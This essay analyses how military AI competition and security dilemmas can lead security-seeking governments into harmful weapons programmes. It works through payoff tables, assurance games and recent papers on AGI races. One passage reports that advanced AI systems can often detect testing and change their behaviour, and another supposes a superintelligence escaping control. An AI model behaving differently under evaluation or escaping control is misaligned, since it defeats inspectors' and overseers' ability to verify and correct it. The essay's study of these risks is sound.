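# How military competition can push well-meaning governments into harmful AI programmes

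## The argument and the terms it needs

Military competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is states' effort to gain an edge over one another, or to avoid losing one, by using machine learning and autonomy in weapons, targeting, intelligence, cyber operations, planning and command. A recurring claim is that this competition can push a government to build systems it thinks are dangerous. Fear of what a rival will do if the government holds back is enough, even if the government does not want conquest.

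In a speech in Washington on 2 May 2016, Robert Work, then US Deputy Secretary of Defense, considered what would happen if competitors "go to Terminators", meaning weapons that decide for themselves, while American machines still only help humans to decide. If the Terminators proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad", he asked, "how would we respond?" *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) treats this question as a classic security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so that they respond. Work worried that bad decisions made faster might win, and that the United States would then have to copy weapons it had good reason to reject. He did want to reject them, and Breaking Defense (2017), a defence news site, later reported his promise: "We are not going to design weapons that decide what target to hit."

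Military AI includes weapons and systems for targeting, intelligence, planning and cyber operations. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). By about 2016, at least 30 countries already had defensive weapons, such as the Patriot missile system, that could fire on their own while a human supervised, according to Scharre's slides in *Ground Robotics*. Russia is now building Lancet drones that circle and pick targets by themselves, according to US officials interviewed by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian for *US, China race to build AI weapons*. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* gives examples of three other uses. For targeting, Israel has used two systems, Lavender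 and Gospel, which sift satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage. For intelligence, NATO has the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon project to recognise objects in surveillance data. For planning, researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. In cyber operations, the US National Security Agency is testing Mythos, a system from the American company Anthropic, on American military networks and on those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Hindustan Times in *US AI arms race*.

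### The five premises

Work's question compresses an argument that has five premises:

1. No authority above states can enforce the promises they make to one another.
2. A government cannot reliably read a rival's intentions or its AI capabilities.
3. Falling behind in military AI costs a state dearly, or its government believes that it does.
4. Going faster means accepting less testing, less reliability or less human control.
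5. No agreement and no self-imposed limit removes the pressure in time.

Conclusion: a government that would prefer mutual restraint adopts a programme that it believes to be harmful.

Theorists of international relations call the condition in premise 1 anarchy, meaning the absence of any authority above governments rather than disorder. Kydd concludes in *International Relations Theory*, a textbook on game theory, that states can therefore bind themselves only to what they already want to do or what they can enforce on each other by threatening punishment. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, November 2026) reports an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents that no court can enforce. Scharre contrasts this situation with the stock market, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden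 collapses in price, and regulators have responded with circuit breakers that halt all trading for a time. Armies whose machines react to each other at similar speed have no regulator, so they would have to agree on a circuit breaker themselves.

On premise 2, Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (2018) distinguishes uncertainty about how a rival will use AI from uncertainty about how powerful the rival's AI will become. He points out that in the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but none knew how they would work together in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Today governments classify their military AI budgets, and Frenkel and colleagues describe operatives from China, Russia and the United States watching one another's factory lines, parades and arms deals for clues. The premise holds to varying degrees,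 because, as Meserole notes, a state can show what it has, as China's navy did when it publicly tested a fleet of more than 50 drones.

The best-known statement of premise 3 came from Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, in August 2016. *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (Breaking Defense, 2016) reports that he told an Army conference, "Others are going to do it." He said they would be less constrained, and that the United States would have "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not follow. The second half of the premise ("or its government believes that it does") is needed because governments act on mistaken beliefs as well as true ones. A critic who proves that autonomy brings little advantage has shown that the fear is unfounded, but governments may still act on it.

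Kendall also gave an example of premise 4. He had watched an Israeli experiment in which a tank automatically detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed, then waited for a human to pull the trigger. He said it would take "nothing" to automate that last step. Waiting for the human takes time, but it is also the only point at which somebody can notice a mistake, so greater speed in this sort of battle means less human control. Speed in fielding, which means getting a new system to the troops before the rival does, leaves less time for testing. Scharre distinguishes the two kinds of speed, and a government can feel pressure for one without the other.

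Premise 5 includes the words "in time" because a treaty that arrives after every large army has built its doctrine around autonomous weapons relieves little of the pressure that produced them. The premise also covers limits that governments impose on themselves. Patrick Murphy, the Army's Undersecretary, responded to Kendall the same day by telling reporters that competitors might not share American values about protecting civilians, "but that's not something we're going to compromise". If governments can keep such a limit for as long as it matters, premise 5 is false and the argument fails, even if the other four premises are true.

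Even with all five in place, the conclusion holds only if falling behind would do more harm than the programme. If a rival's fast machines decide so badly that they shoot their own side or start fights their owners did not want, the right answer to Work's question is not to match them. Scharre similarly says that militaries want systems they can trust and forces they can control, and that this discourages haste.

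### Payoffs and equilibrium

In the table, two governments, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or build a dangerous system. A payoff is a number for how good a government considers an outcome. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing only its own choice, and this table has two. If both restrain, a government that starts to build drops from 4 to 3. If both build, a government that stops drops from 2 to 1. So two governments that both prefer mutual restraint can still get stuck with mutual building.

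A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain itself. Restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more only if *p* is greater than one half. A government that puts the chance at 40 per cent expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from building, so it builds, even though it would gladly give up the weapon if B did the same.

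Each premise plays a part in this calculation. Anarchy prevents B from making A a binding promise, and the difficulty of reading B keeps *p* low. Mutual building is worth 2 rather than 4 because the weapons are dangerous and haste adds to the danger. The harm of falling behind is the difference between 2 and 1 in the column where B builds, and its size strongly affects the threshold. If A thinks that restraint against a building rival is a catastrophe worth −5, the same calculation gives a threshold of seven eighths, and even fairly high trust is no longer enough. Premise 5 means that nothing will change these numbers before the governments must choose.

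The result depends on the payoffs chosen. If A valued building alone at 5, because it thought an edge safer than parity, it would build even against a rival it trusted completely, and mutual restraint would not be an equilibrium. The result also depends on governments calculating their payoffs. Kydd calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough to the truth in some contexts.

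### What "well-meaning" and "harmful" mean

Here, a "well-meaning" government means a security-seeking state, one that wants to be safe and would accept mutual restraint if it could trust others to keep to it. A greedy state, by contrast, wants gains at others' expense even when it is already safe. This distinction is central to the work of the political scientist Charles Glaser, especially his *Rational Theory of International Politics*. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard prescription against a greedy state is deterrence; the remedy for an insecure state is less simple, because measures that would deter it may also frighten it.

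A security-seeking state need not be kind, democratic or careful. It can be careless of civilian lives and still want nothing beyond its own borders. Kendall's fear that others would be "much more ruthless" in how they used autonomy therefore doesn't imply that they seek conquest, though people often interpret such remarks that way. The argument requires only that the government whose conduct it explains be security-seeking. It becomes more troubling if the rival is security-seeking too, because both are then arming against aggression that neither intends.

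"Harmful" has at least three senses. First, a programme may be worse for the state that adopts it than mutual restraint would have been, which is the sense used in the table. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. German interest in it grew partly out of fear of French research, and gas increased the suffering of soldiers on both sides without giving either a significant advantage. Second, a programme may endanger all states, including bystanders, because a malfunction sets off a crisis or because fighting moves faster than political leaders can follow. Third, it may harm civilians. Toby Walsh, the Australian AI researcher who led the 2015 campaign against autonomous weapons, told Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, that armies would at first field "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians.

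These harms do not always occur together. A crude autonomous weapon could kill many civilians and still win the war for its owner, leaving the owner better off than under mutual restraint. An accurate targeting system could spare civilians (the Belfer Center mentions software that detects them and pauses an attack) while leaving diplomats less time to end a crisis. So evidence about one kind of harm is only weak evidence about the others. The argument's conclusion strictly requires only that the adopting government expects to end up worse off than under mutual restraint. It usually expects this because of the danger to everyone, and harm to foreign civilians counts only as far as the government cares about them.

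### Explaining a programme and defending it

Explaining a programme means saying why a government adopted it. Excusing it means saying that the government did wrong, but under a pressure that lessens the blame. Justifying it means saying that the government did right. The five premises, if true, explain a programme. Politicians and officials easily move from explaining a programme to justifying it, and Kendall's audience seems to have suspected him of doing so. A Pentagon spokesman later wrote to Breaking Defense that Kendall "never suggested that the department should or would change our policies or values", and had only described how American care for civilians might put the United States at a disadvantage.

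A justification would also have to show that the danger avoided was worth the harm done to others, and that no milder course was open. It would have to address the government's own part in making the premises true. A state that hides its capabilities, for example, helps to keep premise 2 true for its rivals. In November 2026, at a UN-backed conference in Geneva, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a proposal for early negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They may have had good reasons, but a government that helps to prevent a treaty cannot treat the lack of one as beyond its control. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, predicted a dispute over responsibility when he told Conn that each participant would point at the other and say, "Hey, I'm not racing!"

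### From the 2015 open letter to the present

The argument reached a wide public on 28 July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers released an open letter at one of their field's main conferences. The copy hosted by Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, lists Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) says that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". It argues that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no costly or rare raw materials, so every significant power could mass-produce them. The signatories accepted that this pressure exists but denied premise 5, because they thought the race could still be prevented. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous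 weapons beyond meaningful human control, and cited the treaties against chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons as evidence that bans can work.

Campaigners still reason this way, with more urgency. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement Human Rights Watch published ahead of the Geneva conference, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations to open before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice". The outcome was instead a two-year mandate to draft an instrument whose legal force is still undecided, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

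Advocates of speed start from the same fear but draw the opposite conclusion. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief buyer, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it". Scharre cites this sentence as the kind of message that can feed a race. By January 2026 the view had become official American strategy, in a memorandum whose best-known phrase is "speed wins", which Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes. In the summer of 2026, when officials in Washington were arguing over whether the armed forces should keep using Anthropic's products, a recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos altogether to "unilateral disarmament", according to Hindustan Times.

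## Why states that want only safety still arm

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. The British historian Herbert Butterfield described the same problem in *History and Human Relations* (1951) as an "irreducible dilemma". Herz traced it to anarchy, while Butterfield blamed fear and human sinfulness and thought it lay behind every war. Herz did not go that far, and the Second World War supports him, because Nazi Germany wanted conquest and its neighbours were not dealing with a frightened state they needed to calm.

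Butterfield also noticed one reason that rivals are hard to read (premise 2). A government knows that it means no harm, so it finds it hard to believe that its own weapons frighten anyone. When a rival arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. If Butterfield was right, better intelligence about the rival's factories would not be enough to prevent this mistake, because part of it lies in how the government sees itself.

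In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explains when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. He argues that anarchy, the lack of any authority above states, can leave all states worse off than they need be, even if they would all gladly keep the status quo.

Premise 1 is plainly true, but it explains less than it seems to. Britain and France have no authority above them that could stop either from destroying the other with nuclear weapons, yet neither arms against the other. Glaser made the general point in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that anarchy, the absence of such an authority, is constant, while the appeal of cooperation and the risk of war vary a great deal. Alexander Wendt, a critic of this tradition, holds that security dilemmas come from states learning to assume the worst about each other, not from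 anarchy. Glaser replies that Jervis had in mind a situation created by geography and technology, which friendlier habits would not abolish. The British and French case suggests that habits matter too, since neither country fears the other's missiles.

### Four worlds and three AI systems

Jervis proposed two variables that together give four worlds. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier for a state to destroy a rival's forces and take its territory than to hold its own. The second is whether a rival can tell weapons and postures meant for defence from those meant for attack.

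| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot tell defensive arms from offensive ones** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states behave like aggressors, and arms races are likely | The dilemma is real but milder: a state can often make itself safe without endangering others |
| **Rivals can tell them apart** | Little dilemma, but aggression may pay; a state that prepares to attack gives warning | "Doubly safe": states can buy protection that threatens nobody |

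An air-defence autopilot is software that lets a missile battery detect and shoot down incoming weapons without waiting for its crew. It seems to belong in the doubly safe world, because short-range interceptors cannot seize territory and satellites can see where the launchers stand. But a battery that travels with a tank column protects an attack. A near-perfect missile shield would be more dangerous still, because its owner could strike first and then block the retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists such a shield among the things that some analysts fear from very advanced AI. It also reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat the shield.

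A drone swarm is harder to place in the table. The same few hundred drones can stop an armoured advance or clear the way for one, and a photograph of them in storage doesn't show which they are for, so the swarm belongs in the top row. Its column depends on the target. Cheap drones that destroy whatever moves in the open help the defender, which puts a swarm guarding a land border in the milder world. A swarm that could find and destroy mobile nuclear missile launchers belongs in the doubly dangerous world, because it would give an advantage to whoever struck first.

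The clearest case of double danger is the cyber agent, a program that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks on its own. Finding a flaw to repair it and finding one to break in are the same work until the last step. The National Security Agency's tests of Mythos, on both American and foreign networks, are an example of one system doing both. Secrecy makes the problem worse. A navy can show off its drones and still use them, as China's did, but a government cannot reassure anyone by revealing how it would enter a rival's network, because the rival would then know what to repair.

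Critics of Jervis's scheme, especially the "offensive realists", who think that states seek as much power as they can get, object that almost any weapon can be used for both attack and defence, and that leaders in the same period disagree about which side has the advantage. Glaser would answer the first objection by comparing the balance between attack and defence when both sides have the weapon with the balance when neither has it. If swarms on both sides of a border make it harder to cross than before, swarms favour defence there, even though each swarm can attack. The second objection is harder to answer. Before 1914 strategists believed that attack would win quickly and planned for it, but trench warfare proved them wrong. Governments can act only on their estimates of the balance, so a false belief that attack has the advantage can produce the doubly dangerous world on its own.

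### Why software is hard to read

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". The same trained model can run in one drone or in ten thousand at almost no extra cost, and an update can turn a surveillance drone into an attack drone without changing how it looks. By counting chips and data centres, governments can learn how much computing power a rival has, but little about how its army uses it. Satellites also have no single object to watch because AI is, as Meserole notes, an enabling technology that armies build into tanks, submarines, command centres and supply systems.

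Inspection on site would help less than it does with missiles. A trained model is a file of numbers, often billions of them, and reading the file does not show what the model will do. Inspectors would have to run it. Even then, as Rendall and colleagues note, advanced systems can frequently tell when somebody is testing them, and some of them change their behaviour. An inspector who can run a targeting program for long enough can also look for ways to fool it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, connect this to a general finding by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Often no level of monitoring does both, and states then prefer to pay for an arms race. (Designers of verification schemes are trying to find such a level for AI.)

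Jervis asked whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI, the rival must first tell a weapon from a civilian product. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggest looking at two properties of any technology with both military and civilian uses: how easily outsiders can distinguish those uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Arms control agreements work best when the uses are easy to distinguish and the technology is not deeply built into either. Katzke and Futerman judge the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI "nearly indistinguishable" and expect both to be widespread. They conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

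Premise 2 is weaker where the technology is commercial. Companies publish results and sell and promote their products, and Meserole counts markets as an important source of information about what a rival can do. He therefore warned against cutting the American and Chinese industries off from each other, because each side would know less about the other, even though it would also depend on it less. He preferred export controls on selected technologies, combined with official channels for sharing information about them.

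But a government can know a rival's products without knowing its intentions. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable people at most mental work. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues found that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people. If they are right, an American government that treats the race as an established fact is underestimating the chance of Chinese restraint.

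### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Jervis borrows a story from Rousseau. Hunters who work together can trap a stag, and all eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets a small meal and the stag escapes. No hunter prefers rabbit to stag, so each leaves his post only if he suspects another is about to leave. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. Here is an illustrative version for two governments, with A's payoff first:

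| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The only change from the earlier table is that a government that holds back against an armed rival now gets 0 instead of 1. If *p* is again A's estimate of the chance that B holds back, A now expects 4*p* from restraint and still expects 2 + *p* from arming, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from arming, so it arms.

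This threshold depends on how much a government would lose by each of two mistakes. If it holds back while its rival arms, it gets 0 when it could have had 2, a loss of 2. If it arms while its rival holds back, it gets 3 when it could have had 4, a loss of 1. The confidence it needs that its rival will hold back is the first loss divided by the sum of both, 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two-thirds. Jervis's variables affect these losses. Where defence has the advantage, a restrained state suffers less at the hands of an armed one. If its payoff rises from 0 to 1 as a result, the threshold falls to one half.

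If A thinks having an edge is safer than parity, like the government in the earlier case, then arming against a restrained rival is worth 5, and A does better by arming whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back.

The assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma can look identical from outside, since in both, two armed governments wish that neither had armed. Good information is enough to solve the assurance game, because a government that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to arm. In the prisoner's dilemma, that certainty makes arming more tempting, and only a change in the payoffs helps. Jervis shows that cooperation becomes more likely even there when exploiting a rival brings little gain, being exploited does little harm, and mutual arming is expensive.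 An official who says "we can't trust them" is describing an assurance game, unless he would build the weapon even with perfect trust.

### How fear spreads

A government that believes its rival is peaceful may still arm because it suspects that the rival does not trust it. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) modelled this worry in *Arms Races and Negotiations*. Two players decide simultaneously whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own inclination to arm but can only guess at the other's. Each player almost certainly prefers that neither arms, but would arm if it expected the other to. There is a small probability that a player is instead a type that always arms. Baliga and Sjöström found conditions under which an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, even if the probability of the always-arming type is arbitrarily small. The working-paper version calls the cause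 a "multiplier effect".

An example with invented numbers, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose 10 per cent of governments always arm. The other 90 per cent do not arm if they are confident enough that their rival won't, and the confidence they need is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. No government knows which kind its rival is.

Since 10 per cent always arm, nobody can be more than 90 per cent confident. Governments that need more than that will arm as well. They are a tenth of the 90 per cent, or 9 per cent of the total, so the armed share rises to 19 per cent. Confidence can now be no higher than 81 per cent, and governments that need more than 81 per cent arm, which brings the share to 27.1 per cent. By the tenth step it has reached 65 per cent, and by the twentieth 88 per cent. To find where the process ends, let *a* be the final armed share. A rival then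 restrains itself with probability 1 − *a*, and among the 90 per cent a fraction *a* needs more confidence than that. So

*a* = 0.1 + 0.9*a*,

and the only solution is *a* = 1. Every government arms, although nine in ten would have preferred not to. If only 1 per cent always arm, the equation becomes *a* = 0.01 + 0.99*a*, and the solution is the same.

The steps take place in governments' reasoning, so each government can work through all of them and order the weapons the same day.

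The result depends heavily on how nervous the other governments are. Suppose they all need exactly the two-thirds confidence of the previous table. When the 10 per cent arm, the chance of meeting restraint is still 90 per cent, so the rest can hold back, although universal arming is also an equilibrium if everybody expects it. Even if governments differ in how much confidence they need, arming stops spreading at once if none needs more than 80 per cent. Fear spreads to everyone in the example because there are governments at every level of nervousness, including some that need near-certainty. Whether any great power needs that much certainty about military AI is an empirical question that cannot be settled with this model.

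Baliga and Sjöström then let the players talk before they choose. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the messages bind nobody and have no direct effect on payoffs. If the always-arming type is sufficiently improbable, there is an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero. This gives some reason to value talks that produce no treaty. But it doesn't guarantee that talking will work, because games of this kind always have another equilibrium in which each side ignores what the other says.

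### Which game military AI resembles

Recent papers on AI races disagree about which game-theory model best describes such a race. Most of them study AGI or superintelligence, so their conclusions only partly apply to drones and targeting software.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma, because a state gains more from mutual restraint than from winning alone. For the sake of argument, they accept what advocates of a race for superintelligence believe: the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then argue that these beliefs make racing a bad idea. A rival that saw such a project nearing completion might attack its data centres to avoid being left helpless. If the system slipped out of control, the country that built it would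 face something able to overwhelm any army. Even a system under perfect control would give the few people who ran it enormous power over their fellow citizens, which could undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

The paper's illustrative table gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer (if one reads the second player's payoff first, as the description of the game requires). By the rule above, restraint is then the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back. Another example in the paper is an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It regards both results as equally disastrous, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were at least 90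 per cent sure of Chinese restraint. Both examples are assurance games, but the second requires about eight times as much confidence as the first. Showing that states face a trust dilemma is therefore only a first step, because the trust required can be trivial or nearly unobtainable.

Katzke and Futerman are hopeful partly because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see, and would be separate from the ordinary economy until it was finished. Neither is true of drone software, and they would cover autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare in separate agreements.

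*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's, where ψ is a "rivalry coefficient". Work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. A state that pauses to do this work falls behind, so both states cut it to the minimum. The paper leaves safety out of the security formula on the grounds that strategic defeat is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one.

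Because the formula has no term for the harm an unsafe system could do, cutting safety raises a state's score whatever its rival does, even if ψ is zero. Suppose capability is 10 for a state that races and 6 for one that is careful. With ψ at 0.5, two racing states score 5 each and two careful ones score 3 each, so by this formula alone they are better off racing and there is no dilemma. With ψ at 1.5, two racing states score −5 each and two careful ones −3 each, while a lone racer scores 1 and its careful rival −9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a state minds its rival's gains more than it enjoys its own, or if the analysis counts the harm of unsafe AI separately, as Catalini and colleagues do when they compare the outcome with what would be best for the world.

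*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a related model with a "suicide region", in which states race to deploy AGI although they expect to lose by it. This happens when leading has a higher payoff than following, even if both payoffs are negative. If leading is worth −2 and following −5, a government that expects its rival to go ahead will try to go first. In this model, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they do not change the payoffs. But racing at an expected loss does not prove that the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because in an assurance game frightened governments can also settle on an outcome that both dislike.

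*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, falls on both states, and a safe victory is worth 1. The kind of game the states are playing depends on these values. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds.

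| Conditions | Racing is the only stable outcome | Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable | Pausing is the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all; haste helps greatly | *C* below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all; haste helps less | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage 30 per cent smaller; haste helps greatly | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

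When a state races against an equally capable state that pauses, it wins 82 per cent of the time in the first and third rows and 68 per cent in the second. The middle column of thresholds corresponds to the assurance game. Unequal states can also end up in what Roussel and colleagues call "subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

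The authors think that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. These are evidence of public alarm and official interest, but weak evidence of the value a defence ministry would put on *C*. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The model also gives both states the same *C*, although a government that fears catastrophe may face one that does not. The authors leave such differences in belief to future work.

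These papers make different assumptions about whether winning against a restrained rival is better for a state than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman assume it is worse, because what the state wins would endanger it, while Catalini and colleagues assume it is better, because a state's security depends only on relative capability. For Roussel and colleagues, the answer depends on *C*. A government can rank victory first without being greedy. The offensive realist John Mearsheimer argues that no state can be sure of another's intentions, so even a state that wants only to survive should seek all the power it can. On this view, two such states would each see superiority as the safest position, and they would face a prisoner's dilemma even if neither wished the other harm.

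Defensive realists think that states can often be safe without superiority, and they expect rivals to respond when a state seeks it. The value of arming against a restrained rival therefore depends heavily on how long the advantage lasts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement between two blocs that would otherwise race. The side that breaks it first gains some extra chance of winning. But if the other side detects the breach, it can abandon the agreement immediately, and both sides lose the agreement's protection from catastrophe. Quick detection lowers the payoff for arming while the rival holds back, perhaps from 5 in the prisoner's dilemma to less than 4, the payoff for mutual restraint. This would turn the game into an assurance game.

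Most military AI offers a smaller prize than superintelligence and poses a smaller shared danger. A faulty drone swarm may kill its owner's soldiers, but it will not destroy its owner's country, so the argument that winning the race would be ruinous is weaker. Having the better swarm also does not bring world domination. I expect competition over cyber agents to be closer to a prisoner's dilemma than competition over air-defence autopilots, because a cyber agent's owner can exploit an advantage in secret for months before the victim responds.

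### Greedy rivals and costly signals

Everything so far assumes that rivals arm from fear. In what Jervis called the "spiral model", states that seek only security provoke one another, and restraint calms them. The "deterrence model" assumes a greedy rival, whom weakness tempts and arms restrain. The two models therefore imply opposite policies towards a rival that is building weapons, and a government that acts on the wrong model makes its situation worse. Supporters of a military build-up in AI can reasonably argue that reassurance was the wrong response to Germany in the late 1930s.

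The objection is right that arming can be the correct response to a state known to be greedy, and the argument about well-meaning governments does not deny this. But a government rarely knows whether its rival is greedy. Suppose that, in the assurance game above, every security-seeking rival would restrain itself and every greedy one would arm. Restraint then makes sense only if the chance of facing a greedy rival is no more than one in three. A well-meaning government may therefore arm against a rival that it thinks is probably well-meaning too. Deterrence also requires weapons that work, so it gives no reason to deploy a system that its owner cannot control, unless nothing safer would deter the rival.

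Glaser and Kydd suggest that two security-seeking states that mistake each other for greedy ones can correct the mistake by sending costly signals, which are actions that a greedy state would lose too much by imitating. A useful signal must harm a greedy state more than a security-seeking one, as the payoffs used earlier show. Suppose that both states are armed and get 2, and that a signal would persuade the rival to disarm. A security-seeking state would then disarm too and get 4, so it would accept a loss of up to 2 to send the signal. A greedy state would keep its arms and get 5, so it would accept a loss of up to 3. If both kinds of state lost 2.5 by sending the signal, only a greedy state would send it. But if the signal were scrapping long-range strike forces, a security-seeking state might lose only 1, since it has no plans for them, while a greedy state might lose 4. Then only the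 security-seeking state would gain by sending it.

Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and the next year Mikhail Gorbachev announced a cut of half a million troops. Western governments that had doubted his words found these actions harder to dismiss. A rival can count missiles and divisions, but a government that announces the deletion of a targeting program has shown nothing, because it may have kept a copy. To send a convincing signal about AI, a government will probably have to use hardware, for instance by buying short-range interceptors instead of long-range swarms. Katzke and Futerman also mention public promises, since a government loses credibility if it breaks them, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could change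 the payoffs when survival is at stake.

A state can signal peaceful intentions at little risk when defence has the advantage and rivals can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. In the doubly dangerous world, where neither condition holds, the same signal may leave the state open to attack. Signalling is therefore riskiest where states need it most, and this problem is particularly serious for cyber agents.

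Glaser argues that arming can be a state's best choice even if it provokes a response that leaves the state less safe than before, so not every spiral is a blunder. The proper comparison is with what would have happened if the state had not armed. In the assurance game, a government that correctly estimates a 50 per cent chance of restraint by its rival expects a payoff of 2 from restraint and 2.5 from arming. If it arms and the rival does too, it gets only 2, but arming was still its best option given what it knew.

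Glaser's point supports the argument from competition more than it weakens it, because it explains how a government can choose a bad outcome without being foolish. But a government that expects a payoff of 3 from arming because it assumes its rival will not respond has miscalculated. Anyone who says that rivalry forced a government into a programme therefore has to show that the government expected its rival to arm, considered how the rival would react, and chose the programme on that basis.

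## Whether fear of a rival is what drives weapons programmes

A government can be right that its rival is arming and still build its own weapon for some other reason. Premise 3 is that falling behind seriously harms a state, or that its government believes it does. The argument also requires that this belief be the government's reason for building the weapon. Generals, manufacturers and candidates for office want weapons too, and they would cite the rival to justify them whether or not they feared it.

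### Emulation and selection

The theory that competition compels governments owes most to Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argued that states under anarchy come to resemble one another, because those that protect themselves badly suffer for it and the rest copy the weapons and methods of the most successful. This happens through selection, in which a state that falls behind loses territory, wealth or independence, and through emulation, in which a government sees this happen to others and copies the winner in time. Very few states have lost their independence to conquest since 1945, so the theory must now rely mostly on emulation, in which governments act out of fear and can misjudge what threatens them.

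Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, extended the theory in 2015 from weapons to technology in general. He restated it in February 2025 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. He argued that when a new technology opens a door, "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". He was answering historians who dislike the idea that technology drives history, and who often say that people choose whether to walk through the door. Groups can ignore an invention until one of them uses it to gain an advantage. The others must then eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group, even if nobody wants the result.

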